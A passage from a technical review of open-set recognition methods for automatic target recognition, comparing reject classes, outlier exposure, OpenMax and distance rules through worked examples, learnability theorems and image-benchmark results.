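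OpenMax accepts a bounded region, at least in the space of logits, because the reject probability rises with distance from every class. Cosine distance alone would not give this bound because it compares only the directions of two lists of logits, so an object could lie far out along the right direction and still count as close. Bendale and Boult therefore combined cosine distance with ordinary (Euclidean) distance.

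A bounded region doesn't exclude objects that closely resemble the known types. Bendale and Boult say their system is unlikely to reject an unknown class that is a fine-grained variant of a known one, such as another species of shark. A vehicle outside the library that shares a chassis with a target would be hard to reject for the same reason.

#### Features that hide the difference

Every distance rule relies on features that place non-targets away from targets. The network learned its features to separate the library types from one another, and that training doesn't reward it for preserving other details. If a long gun barrel is enough to separate the tank from the other types, a bridge girder may produce much the same features as a tank, and no distance cut-off could then tell them apart. Bisgin and colleagues point out more generally that methods applied after training can't repair features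 in which known and unknown classes already overlap. This is a reason to train on negatives even if the final decision uses distance, since the negatives can push the network to keep details that distinguish them from targets. Such training improves the features only for non-targets that those details also distinguish.

### What each rule needs

Designers can combine the rules, for instance by training with the entropic open-set loss and then applying OpenMax. The table lists what each rule requires when used alone.

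| Rule | Negatives | Cut-off | Feature space in which distance means something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject class | Real examples, in training | Optional; the recognizer can reject when the reject output is largest | Not needed |
| PROSER | None; it blends known targets | A constant added to the reject logit, set on held-out targets | Not needed for distances, but blends must resemble non-targets |
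| Outlier exposure | Real examples, in training | On the top probability | Not needed |
| Softmax, logit or energy threshold | None in training; needed to set a false positive rate | On the score | Not needed |
| Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbor distance | None in principle; often used for tuning | On the distance | Needed |
| OpenMax | None for the Weibull fit; used for tuning | On the final probability, plus a tail size and a number of logits to revise | Needed, in the space of logits |

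## What the argument from unseen negatives proves

A reject class and outlier exposure both need real examples of non-targets, and no developer can supply examples of every kind. Training on some kinds of non-target therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will reject the others. It doesn't follow, as critics of the reject class sometimes conclude, that a reject class can reject only the kinds of object in its training data. How often it fails on unseen non-targets has to be measured in experiments. Parts of the argument also count against threshold and distance rules.

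### Variety is not enough

Much of the argument comes from *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013), which borrows a line modeled on Tolstoy, "each negative example is negative in its own way." It illustrates this with a dog recognizer trained against frogs and birds. The recognizer's flat boundary leaves the dog region without an outer limit, so a raccoon can land there. The training error does not reveal this, because every frog and bird is on the correct side.

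In their OpenMax paper, Bendale and Boult concede that a developer can always train an "other" class, but add that nobody can train on all possible unknown objects. A developer who relies on a reject class must therefore assume, as the previous section noted, that confident rejection of the training negatives carries over to every unseen non-target. Dhamija and colleagues write this as

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{D}'_b:\ P(\mathcal{U}\mid x)\approx 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \forall z\in\mathcal{D}_a,\ c\in\mathcal{C}:\ P(\mathcal{U}\mid z) > P(c\mid z).$$

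Here $\mathcal{D}'_b$ is the set of training images of seen negatives, $\mathcal{D}_a$ is the set of unseen non-targets, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of known types, and $P(\mathcal{U}\mid x)$ is the reject probability. Dhamija and colleagues note that the assumption is true by construction on most academic data sets, including the object-detection benchmarks PASCAL and MS-COCO. Good scores on these data sets are therefore not evidence that the assumption holds in the field.

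None of this shows that the assumption is false. A rule that rejects every object longer than 15 meters turns away endlessly many kinds of object, and a developer could learn it from a handful of examples. Scheirer and colleagues measure variety with a quantity called openness:

$$\text{openness} = 1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes}+\text{target classes}}}.$$

With three target types and six training classes, openness is 66% for 100 testing classes and 97% for 10,000. Openness depends only on the numbers of classes, so it is the same whether a recognizer rejects all the extra classes or accepts them all.

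A valid argument needs a premise about the boundary as well:

1. The kinds of non-target have no end, and training includes only some of them.
2. Training fixes the boundary only where there are training data.
3. Some unseen non-targets lie elsewhere, in places that the network happens to assign to a target type.
4. The recognizer therefore names those objects as targets.

The claim about the boundary follows from the loss, which is a sum over training images. Two networks that give the same outputs on those images have the same loss, even if they differ elsewhere. For the same reason, the ideal reject output that Bitterwolf and colleagues derived is undefined wherever training supplied neither targets nor negatives. In a real network, the architecture and training procedure determine the outputs there, so the network may reject a bridge it wasn't trained on or classify it as a tank. Whether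 it mistakes real non-targets for targets depends on the particular network and place, and can't be inferred from the endless variety of non-targets.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a recognizer measures a single feature $x$. Targets follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The seen negatives follow the same curve centered on 4, and the two groups are equally common. An ideally trained reject class computes these log odds in favor of rejection:

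$$\log\frac{p(o\mid x)}{p(i\mid x)} = \frac{x^2-(x-4)^2}{2} = 4x-8.$$

The boundary is at $x=2$. The recognizer rejects 2.3% of targets and accepts 2.3% of the seen negatives, and no other rule makes fewer errors in total on these two groups.

Suppose an unseen non-target appears at $x=-10$. The log odds are −48, so the reject probability is about $10^{-21}$ and the recognizer labels the object a target with near certainty. The arithmetic is correct, because the formula compares only two possibilities, and an object at −10 is extremely improbable as a target but far more improbable as a seen negative. A distance rule that rejects anything with $|x|$ above 3 would reject this object, because it tests only whether the object is typical of the targets.

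The training data do not determine how a network classifies an object at −10. In a training set of 10,000 targets, the chance that any falls below −5 is about 0.3%. A network whose log odds follow the straight line $4x-8$ accepts the object. Another network could follow the same line down to −5 and then bend upward, and it would have the same training loss but reject the object.

The example also refutes the strong version of the argument. An object at $x=50$ is far from all the training data, yet the reject class rejects it with log odds of 192. The class generalizes to every object above 2, seen or unseen, and fails only on non-targets below 2.

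An unseen non-target at $x=1$ passes both rules because the feature doesn't separate it from the targets, not because it is unfamiliar. The reject-class rule gives it a 98% probability of being a target, and it is well inside the distance limit. To exclude it, the distance rule would need a cut-off of 1, which would also discard 32% of real targets. Collecting examples would not help much either. If the developer trained on non-targets centered on 1, the boundary would move to 0.5, and the recognizer would reject 31% of targets while still accepting 31% of those non-targets.

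Adding negatives on the other side closes the gap. Suppose half the training negatives are centered on 4 and half on −4. The log odds become

$$\log\frac{p(o\mid x)}{p(i\mid x)} = \log\cosh(4x) - 8,$$

which is positive whenever $|x|$ exceeds about 2.17. The accepted region is now an interval, and the object at −10 is outside it.

| | Reject class, negatives at 4 | Reject class, negatives at 4 and −4 | Distance rule, limit 3 |
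|---|---|---|---|
| Object at −10 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Object at 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Object at 50 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Targets rejected | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Seen negatives accepted | 2.3% | 3.4% | 16% |

The distance rule protects more widely, but it doesn't use what is known about the negatives, so it accepts about seven times as many of them as the first reject class does (bottom row). Tightening its limit to 2 would lower the share of negatives it accepts to 2.3%, but it would then reject 4.6% of targets.

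### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues turned the worry about distant objects into a quantity that a training method can minimize. Far from the training data, they argue, there is no reason to prefer one label to another, so every label should count as equally likely. A probability can't be spread evenly over an infinite space, so they work inside a large ball $S_o$ that contains all the training targets. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, define open space $\mathcal{O}$ as the part of that ball farther than a chosen radius $r$ from every training target. Open space risk is then

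$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx},$$

where $f(x)$ is 1 if the recognizer names a target at $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. It is the share of the accepted region that lies far from any known target. Scheirer and colleagues propose choosing the recognizer that minimizes $R_{\mathcal{O}}(f)+\lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)$, where $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ measures the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets how much that error counts.

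In the one-dimensional example, let the training targets span −4 to 4 and let $r$ be 1, so open space begins at −5 and 5. If the ball runs from −20 to 20, the first reject class accepts everything from −20 to 2, a length of 22. Open space makes up 15 of that, so the risk is 68%. With a ball from −100 to 100, the risk is 93%. The distance rule and the reject class with negatives on both sides have zero open space risk for both balls.

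The formula's dependence on the size of the ball is a weakness, but a worse one is that it measures volume without regard to where non-targets fall. If nothing in the field ever measures below −5, the recognizer with a risk of 93% makes no errors there, while one with zero risk can still accept any number of non-targets at 1. Scheirer and colleagues call the formula only one theoretical possibility and note that it leaves out the costs of errors and the frequencies of the classes. It identifies rules that accept objects without limit on distance, but it can't predict a false positive rate.

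Their own remedy, the "1-vs-set machine", was partial. It adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so the accepted region becomes a slab between two planes. The slab is an interval when there is one feature, but with two or more it still extends to infinity along the planes, as *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out.

### Why more dimensions make it harder

With one feature, an accepted region has two sides, and a cluster of negatives on each side can bound it. In a network with 2,000 features, negatives have to cover far more directions.

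Consider 100 independent features, with targets centered on zero in all of them and a standard deviation of 1 in each. The developer is thorough and collects 200 clusters of negatives, one centered at 4 and one at −4 along every feature. Targets and negatives are again equally common. Now an unseen object measures 2 on every feature. The sum of its squared features is 400, while for targets that sum averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, and for the training negatives it averages 116. The object is much farther from the targets than the negatives are. An ideal reject class nonetheless gives it a two-thirds probability of being a target:

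$$\frac{p(o\mid x)}{p(i\mid x)} = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\big(e^{4x_j-8}+e^{-4x_j-8}\big) \approx \frac{1}{2}.$$

No single feature is extreme enough to match any cluster of negatives. The same holds if any number of the 2s become −2. That gives $2^{100}$ such corners, or about $10^{30}$, which is too many for a developer to put a cluster of negatives in each.

A distance rule easily rejects all of them, since 400 is 21 standard deviations above the average for targets. But with the limit set to keep 95% of targets, it accepts about 70% of the negatives that the developer did collect, because a shift of 4 in one feature hardly changes a sum over 100 features. A classifier with a reject class accepts roughly 30% of those negatives when it also keeps 95% of targets. Which rule is better depends on which objects actually turn up, and the number of dimensions doesn't determine that. Real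 objects may never occupy most of those corners.

### Whether diverse negatives teach a general boundary

The best reply to the argument is that unseen non-targets may differ from targets in the same ways that seen ones do. If so, a varied enough collection of negatives would teach the network a general boundary. Hendrycks and colleagues built outlier exposure on this idea. For classifiers of small images, they took their negatives from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of photographs from the web. After this training, a network that read house numbers could also detect emojis and letters from street signs, although its negatives were natural photographs. At the cut-off that caught 95% of unfamiliar images, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 6.3% to 0.1% for house numbers and from 35% to 10% for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten everyday classes. For CIFAR-100,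 which has 100 narrower classes, it fell only from 63% to 39%.

These are large gains on test sets that the network had not trained on, and they show that a network can learn to recognize negatives beyond those in its training collection. They are weaker evidence about new kinds of object, because a web collection of that size probably includes many of the kinds of thing in the tests, even though Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures from it. Radar developers have no comparable collection.

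The reply applies to a reject class as much as to outlier exposure, because both learn the same thing from the negatives. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that, for ideally trained networks, four scores rank images in the same order:

- the reject output;
- a separate two-way classifier that tells targets from negatives;
- the energy score of a network trained to have high energy on negatives;
- the ratio of the density of targets to the density of negatives.

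Each is equivalent to $p(i\mid x)$, the probability that the object is a target when the alternatives are the training negatives. Outlier exposure combines that probability with how clearly one target type stands out from the rest. In the one-dimensional example, $p(i\mid x)$ is almost exactly 1 at −10, so outlier exposure doesn't train the network to even out its scores there. The object would be rejected only if the network happened to give the target types similar scores.

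The proofs assume unlimited data and perfect training, but measurements are consistent with them. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the share of unfamiliar images each method accepted at a cut-off that kept 95% of familiar ones, averaged over five pairings of familiar images and training negatives. An ordinary classifier accepted 61%, while outlier exposure and the versions of the reject class all accepted between 19% and 20%.

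An average can hide the hardest cases. When CIFAR-10 was paired with negatives from OpenImages, a large and varied photograph collection, the reject output accepted almost none of the held-out OpenImages pictures and no classroom photographs. But it accepted 72% of the pictures from CIFAR-100, whose classes include pickup trucks, which resemble the automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10. The ordinary classifier, trained without negatives, accepted 60%. The network trained with negatives accepted 55% when it was scored by its highest probability for a single known class instead of by its reject output. It had learned from the varied negatives to recognize scenes and objects unlike its classes, but it had learned little about near relatives, which are the confusers in target recognition.

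Generalizing to most unseen negatives may not be enough for ATR. In the earlier example with one target among 2,000 candidates, the false positive rate had to fall to about 0.045% for half the declarations to be correct. Suppose one non-target in ten belongs to an unseen kind and the recognizer rejects every seen negative. To reach that rate, it would still have to reject more than 99.5% of the unseen ones. Rejecting nine in ten of them would be impressive in a benchmark, but the overall false positive rate would be 1%.

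### Confidence far from the data

Threshold rules need no negatives in training, but they can have the same problem. In the one-dimensional example, the trouble came from a score that kept growing in one direction, and an ordinary classifier's score does this too. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, the most common family, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. These networks replace negative values with zero at each layer and otherwise only multiply and add. They divide the inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input.

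Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Since there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the leading logit and any other is

$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the slopes and the constant for type $k$ in that region. The gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax probability of the leading type approaches 1. The proof needs only that no two types have identical slopes, and it covers almost every starting input. With two types and a gap that grows by 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$, the top probability is 99.3% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=20$. A cut-off on the top probability can't reject these inputs. Nor does it help to divide all the logits by a constant, a standard way to make a network less confident. Dividing by 10 would only move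 the 99.3% point out to $\alpha=100$.

A reject class is one more output of the same kind of network, so the theorem covers it too. Far out in almost any direction, the network picks one output with near certainty, either the reject class or a target type, depending on the slopes. In the one-dimensional example, it picks rejection to the right and the target to the left.

The theorem has a limit that matters for images. It requires inputs that can grow forever, while pixel values in a photograph have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore don't claim that it applies directly to images. They do show that a different kind of network escapes it. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training images:

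$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}.$$

Far from all the training images, every logit approaches zero and the probabilities become nearly equal, so a threshold rejects the input. A threshold can therefore reject distant objects, but the score it is applied to must fall with distance.

For ordinary networks, Hein and colleagues returned to training on negatives, teaching the network to spread probability evenly across the classes on noise images. The network still gave confident predictions on images close to the noise it had trained on. They then searched within 0.3 per pixel of each noise image, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the version that made the network most confident, and trained on that instead. This lowered the network's confidence on noise and on unrelated sets of photographs. The first result bears directly on the missing premise, because it shows that training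 on a negative sometimes constrains the network little beyond that one image.

A more general objection to thresholds, from the 2019 survey *Learning and the Unknown*, is that an object can be unknown even when the classifier's output is not uncertain. The objects at 1 and −10 are both examples.

### What distance rules can guarantee

A distance rule is the natural way to reject objects at −10. Bendale and Boult proved in a 2014 paper that if a score is a sum of functions that decrease with distance from known training examples, some cut-off makes the open space risk as small as the designer likes. The score has to keep depending on distance in this way, though. The classifier they started from assigns an image to the class with the nearest average and converts the distances to probabilities with softmax. With class averages at 0 and 1, softmax gives an object at −20 a probability of almost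 exactly 1 for the class at 0, because the object is slightly closer to that class. Bendale and Boult tested a cut-off on these probabilities with 50 to 200 known ImageNet categories and 100 unknown ones, and it did about as badly as no rejection at all. A cut-off on the distance itself worked much better.

They warn that at the cut-off where their theorem's open space risk reaches zero, the recognizer may generalize very little or not at all, because the accepted region may have shrunk to the immediate surroundings of the training images. Any useful cut-off is therefore a compromise, and they chose theirs on a mixture of known and unknown categories. In the OpenMax paper they say that a cut-off on distance is hard to set because it depends on the unknown unknowns. Part of the argument against the reject class therefore also applies to setting the distance limit. A developer who tunes the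 limit on trees, barns and pickup trucks knows that it will reject objects very far from the training images, but has no assurance that it will reject bridges.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study how well a method trained only on targets can reject non-targets. They call the problem learnable if some training method, given more and more target images, approaches the lowest achievable error for every combination of targets and non-targets that might occur. They prove that it is not learnable if any combination may occur. The main obstacle is overlap between targets and non-targets. A rule can avoid all errors on targets by accepting everything, or all errors on non-targets by rejecting everything, but no rule can do both when the two groups overlap. The best compromise depends on how common non-targets are and where they lie, and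 target images give no information about either.

Even when targets and non-targets don't overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that, for recognizers built from fully connected networks, the problem is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but a gray image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about $10^{2466}$ values, so meeting it offers no practical reassurance. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. To succeed, a single rule must be nearly the best one for every set of non-targets that could accompany the same targets. In the one-dimensional example, an interval around zero nearly meets that requirement if non-targets can appear at −10 or 4, but fails if they can also appear at 1.

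Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and then found conditions that reverse it. They allowed the method to use any rule whatever and to keep collecting targets for as long as it needed, with no fixed number in advance. Separate groups were still not enough, because any finite set of target images is consistent with infinitely many arrangements of targets and non-targets. Either of two further conditions makes the problem learnable:

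- a guaranteed gap, so that every non-target lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from every possible target;
- smooth densities, meaning a limit on how abruptly either the targets or the non-targets can thin out.

Their method for the gap case accepts an object only if no arrangement consistent with the training images could make it a non-target. When the gap is $\tau$, the method accepts everything within $\tau$ of some training target. This is the nearest-neighbor rule with $k=1$, so here the theory supports a rule that designers already use. A designer can determine in advance how many training images are needed only if there is a limit on how widely the targets spread, and that number can grow exponentially with the number of features. For example, a region ten times as wide as the gap in each of ten features contains ten billion cells of the gap's width. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest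 that detection methods do well on benchmarks partly because the benchmark data have favorable properties such as gaps.

These theorems assume training on targets alone, so they apply directly to threshold and distance rules. A reject class is also trained on examples of non-targets, but these help only if they have something in common with the non-targets it hasn't seen. If unseen non-targets could be anything that isn't a target, the examples would provide no information about them, and a reject class would have no advantage over threshold and distance rules.

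The gap condition is the doubtful one for ATR. A bridge or a telephone wire may well be far from every target in a good feature space, but a howitzer outside the library may have no gap from one inside it, especially once camouflage, damage and viewing angle have spread out the features of both. The earlier stages of the processing chain make this worse. Lincoln Laboratory's discriminator discarded candidates whose measurements lay far from those of the training targets, so objects like the one at −10 would seldom have reached the classifier, at least when the two stages measured similar properties. Objects like the one at 1 would have reached it, and rejecting them requires a feature on which they differ from the targets.

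## Image benchmarks that separate seen from unseen negatives

A fair test of how well training on some negatives teaches a network to reject unseen ones needs three groups of classes: targets, negatives used in training, and negatives that appear only in testing. Most of the controlled evidence comes from experiments between 2018 and 2024 on handwritten characters and everyday photographs. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined how the choice of negatives changes the result.

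### Digits, letters and photographs

When Dhamija and colleagues published their comparison in 2018, they knew of no earlier formal test of a reject class on unseen classes. In one experiment, they trained a network with the ten handwritten digits as targets and Latin letters as negatives, then tested it on Devanagari characters, letters in computer typefaces and CIFAR-10 photographs.

The other experiment used the ten CIFAR-10 classes as targets. The classes in CIFAR-100 are grouped with related classes, and Dhamija and colleagues used half of the groups as negatives in training and the other half for testing, so no unseen class shared a group with a training negative. They also tested this network on house numbers. The table gives the CCR at 1% FPR.

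| Targets | Seen negatives | Unseen test images | Softmax threshold | Reject class | Entropic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Letters | Devanagari characters | 8% | 75% | 96% |
| Digits | Letters | Letters in computer typefaces | 50% | 91% | 95% |
| Digits | Letters | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of CIFAR-100 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23% | 34% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 46% | 48% | 43% |

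The Devanagari result is strong evidence against the claim that a reject class covers only what it was trained on, because the class rejected most characters of that script after training on Latin letters alone. It was less reliable at stricter settings, and at 0.1% FPR its CCR fell to 44%, against 87% for the entropic loss. Plots of the network's features show why, with most Devanagari characters in the region of the reject class but many near zero, where the digit regions meet, and others well inside the region of a digit.

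The digit network probably exaggerates the benefit of negatives. Dhamija and colleagues gave it only two features per image so that they could plot them, which leaves little room to separate digits from unfamiliar characters unless the network is trained to do so. The CIFAR-10 network had 1,024 features, and its gains were far smaller. On the unseen half of CIFAR-100, the reject class and the entropic loss each added about 11 percentage points, but the network still lost about two targets in three. On house numbers, the reject class added 2 points and the entropic loss did worse than training without negatives. At 0.01% FPR, the entropic loss kept 11% of targets there, against 19% for the plain threshold.

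The Objectosphere loss, which also pushes the features of negatives toward zero, gave the best result on both CIFAR-10 tests when Dhamija and colleagues multiplied the softmax score by the size of the features. It reached 43% on the unseen half of CIFAR-100 and 55% on house numbers. Even the best method therefore lost about half the targets, at an FPR more than twenty times the 0.045% in the earlier example.

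Dhamija and colleagues also varied the negatives used in training. A digit network trained to reject letters could also reject photographs, but one trained to reject photographs could not reject letters. They attribute this to letters sharing many attributes with digits, whereas photographs are nothing like digits. A network can tell a photograph from a digit by a cue as crude as a textured background, which doesn't help with letters. To reject letters, it has to learn in some detail what a digit looks like.

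By analogy, training a target recognizer on patches of forest would do little to help it reject an unlisted howitzer, while training it on unlisted vehicles might also help it reject forest.

### Three ImageNet protocols

Digits and thumbnail photographs are very different from the images a working recognizer handles. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) therefore builds three tests from the standard version of ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. It uses WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to control how similar the groups of classes are.

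| Protocol | Targets | Seen negatives | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs | 116 dog classes | 67 classes of other four-legged animals | 166 classes that are not animals |
| Hunting dogs | 30 hunting-dog classes | 31 other hunting-dog classes | 55 classes of other four-legged animals |
| Mixed | 151 classes of animals, plants and objects | 97 classes from the same families | 164 classes from the same families |

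In the all-dogs protocol, the targets are hard to tell apart, but the unseen classes, such as vehicles and food, are very different from them. In the mixed protocol, the targets are easier to classify but the unseen classes are harder to reject. Classes used in training have about 1,000 training images each, and every class has 50 test images.

In their large-scale evaluation, Bisgin and colleagues trained the same network on each protocol in three ways: on targets alone, with a reject class, and with the entropic loss. In all three cases, they then thresholded the highest softmax probability for any target class. The table gives the AUROC.

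| Protocol | Tested on | Targets only | Reject class | Entropic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs | Seen negatives | 78% | 96% | 99% |
| All dogs | Unseen classes | 88% | 89% | 97% |
| Hunting dogs | Seen negatives | 70% | 86% | 92% |
| Hunting dogs | Unseen classes | 77% | 76% | 82% |
| Mixed | Seen negatives | 74% | 84% | 91% |
| Mixed | Unseen classes | 80% | 81% | 83% |

The reject class raised the AUROC by 10 to 18 points on seen negatives but by at most one point on unseen classes. A developer who tested only on new pictures of the training negatives would have seen a large improvement that almost entirely disappeared on unseen classes. The entropic loss did better on unseen classes, where its gains were 40% as large as on seen negatives in the all-dogs protocol and about 20% as large in the other two.

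In the hunting-dogs protocol, the negatives are closer to the targets than the unseen classes are, just as letters are closer to digits than photographs are. The reject class brought no improvement there, so negatives that resemble the targets don't guarantee protection against things that resemble them less.

#### Why the entropic loss did better

The two methods also weighted the negatives differently, so the advantage of the entropic loss doesn't show that a reject output is the wrong design. Bisgin and colleagues gave the reject class balanced weights. In the mixed protocol, each negative image counted about 1/96 as much as a target image, and the negatives carried less than 1% of the total weight. In entropic training, every image counted equally, so the negatives carried 39%.

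Bitterwolf and colleagues used the same settings for both methods and found little difference between the two methods. Palechor and colleagues also suspected that the balancing had been too drastic. The extra weight reduced accuracy on the target classes in the mixed protocol, from 77.7% without negatives to 76.3% with the entropic loss.

#### Other scores on the same networks

Bisgin and colleagues also applied other rules to the three kinds of network. The next table gives the CCR at 1% FPR on unseen classes. A dash means that no threshold gave a 1% FPR, because too many scores rounded to 1.

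| Protocol | Rule | Targets only | Reject class | Entropic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs | Softmax threshold | 32% | 37% | 41% |
| All dogs | Maximum logit | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| All dogs | OpenMax | 55% | 56% | 59% |
| All dogs | PROSER | – | 26% | 49% |
| Hunting dogs | Softmax threshold | 19% | 15% | 23% |
| Hunting dogs | Maximum logit | 28% | 16% | 27% |
| Hunting dogs | OpenMax | 17% | 20% | 26% |
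| Hunting dogs | PROSER | 22% | 16% | 29% |
| Mixed | Softmax threshold | – | 24% | 29% |
| Mixed | Maximum logit | 21% | 24% | 26% |
| Mixed | OpenMax | – | 24% | 29% |
| Mixed | PROSER | 25% | 27% | 25% |

When the unseen classes were nothing like the targets, the choice of score mattered more than training on negatives. In the all-dogs protocol, a network trained without negatives kept 50% of targets with the maximum logit and 55% with OpenMax, while a network with a reject class and a softmax threshold kept 37%. Bisgin and colleagues tuned OpenMax on held-out images of the targets and seen negatives, but the maximum logit needs no tuning.

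The advantage disappeared when the unseen classes were more similar to the known ones. In the mixed protocol, no method kept more than 29% of targets, and a plain softmax threshold on the entropic network reached that figure. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods improved reasonably on softmax thresholds when known and unknown classes were similar.

PROSER, which adds reject outputs and trains them on blends of targets, was best at 1% FPR only in the hunting-dogs protocol, and only on a network already trained with the entropic loss. The best number of reject outputs varied by protocol, as it did for ordinary classifiers. It was 2, 5 or 10 for networks trained with a reject class and 5, 10 or 100 for entropic networks. A developer would have to search for the best number again for each new target library, using only seen negatives.

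Tuning on seen negatives can give poor results on unseen ones. Bisgin and colleagues also tried the Extreme Value Machine, which estimates the edge of each class from its distance to the other classes. After tuning on seen negatives in the all-dogs protocol, it kept 3% of targets at 1% FPR on unseen classes, while a plain softmax threshold on the same entropic network kept 41%. One partial remedy, suggested by Dhamija and colleagues, is to train on half of the available kinds of negative and tune on the other half, so that tuning uses kinds of object the network hasn't seen.

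These results also show that AUROC can mislead. In the all-dogs protocol, the entropic network's AUROC was 98% with the maximum logit and 95% with OpenMax, but at 1% FPR OpenMax kept 59% of targets and the maximum logit kept 50%.

The length of training can matter as much as the negatives. Palechor and colleagues trained a plain classifier on the all-dogs targets for 120 passes through the data, and it kept 33% of targets at 1% FPR on unseen classes. When they stopped after 20 passes, it kept 54%, about the same as the best entropic network, and its accuracy on the target classes fell by only one point. In the hunting-dogs protocol, early stopping lowered the CCR from 19% to 13%. They chose the stopping point with a score that included seen negatives, so the gain also depended on negatives.

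### The choice of negatives

Outlier exposure looked much stronger than this on the usual small benchmarks. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, reproduced those results, then tried to repeat them at a larger scale. With CIFAR-10 as targets and 300,000 random images as negatives, outlier exposure raised a softmax threshold's average AUROC on six unfamiliar image collections from 93.4% to 98.6%.

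The gain vanished with larger networks, full-size photographs and unseen classes chosen for their similarity to the known ones. In one of these tests, which is close to target recognition, the network learned some aircraft models and had to reject others, divided into easy and hard by how much they resembled the known ones. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum logit.

| Training | Easy unseen aircraft | Hard unseen aircraft |
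|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 91% | 83% |
| Outlier exposure, photographs of places | 88% | 79% |
| Outlier exposure, general web photographs | 74% | 67% |

Negatives made the network worse in both cases, and the more general collection hurt it more. The same happened with bird species and car models. Outlier exposure helped only on the broad ImageNet classes, and only when the negatives were photographs of places. The gain was 2 points on the easy unseen classes and less than 1 on the hard ones.

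To find out why, Wang, Vaze and Han looked up the training images whose features were closest to each test outlier. On the small benchmarks, these were usually training negatives, so the network had in effect trained on near neighbors of the test images. At the larger scale, they were not consistently negatives. The detection score also fell as the distance between the negatives and the test outliers grew, by either of two distance measures. These results explain much of the earlier success of outlier exposure and suggest that the network generalized only a short way, to unseen images that resembled its negatives.

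A correlation across collections could have other causes, since the collections differ in many ways. *BackMix* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison by keeping the targets and test set fixed and changing only the negatives. The targets were the CIFAR-10 classes, and the unseen images came from CIFAR-100.

| Negatives for outlier exposure | Accuracy on targets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
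| None | 95.8% | 87.9% |
| Textures | 76.1% | 77.4% |
| Scenes | 81.1% | 77.3% |
| Flowers | 79.7% | 77.6% |
| Large, varied web collection | 95.4% | 92.6% |

Narrow negatives lowered the network's AUROC by about 10 points and its accuracy on its own targets by 15 to 20 points. The loss function alone can't have caused this, because the same training with the varied collection left accuracy almost unchanged. The pattern was the same with CIFAR-100 as the targets. A developer who can collect only a few kinds of clutter could therefore end up with a worse recognizer than one trained on targets alone.

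Even a broad set of negatives doesn't help with every kind of unfamiliar image. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), outlier exposure improved detection on most of the benchmarks in which the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, but not when they were handwritten digits. The paper attributes this to digits differing so much from natural photographs that features learned from the negatives don't carry over. For such a network, digits are like the object at −10 in the one-dimensional example.

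Results on video are similar. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) tested a reject class on systems that learn to recognize human actions from one or five example clips. The reject class's performance depended heavily on the data set and the underlying network. The suspected cause is that the reject class memorized static features of the scenes in its training negatives and never learned a general idea of an unknown action. The study did not test this explanation directly, but the explanation is consistent with the results on photographs.

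Some newer methods use the negatives as only one of two references. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) fit one set of feature directions to the targets and another to the negatives, then score each image by how much better the target directions reconstruct it than the negative ones. An image that fits neither set has a large error under both, so its score should be near zero, between those of typical targets and typical negatives. A strict enough cut-off would reject it, an assurance that an ordinary reject class does not give. They report clear gains over recent methods, but acknowledge that the negatives are still only one sample of what the network must reject.

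### Pretrained models

The strongest recent result for a reject class comes from a narrow task. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained networks to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. All the networks started from one pretrained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The negatives were 1,600 photographs of miscellaneous things outside the ImageNet classes, and the unseen test images were cars, textures and flowers. The reject class separated the leaves from all three with an AUROC of at least 99.9%. At a threshold that kept 95% of the leaves, the network with the reject class accepted 0.1% of the flowers as leaves and none of the cars or textures. Outlier exposure with the same negatives reached an AUROC of 83% to 93%, and the plain softmax threshold did worse than chance on cars and flowers.

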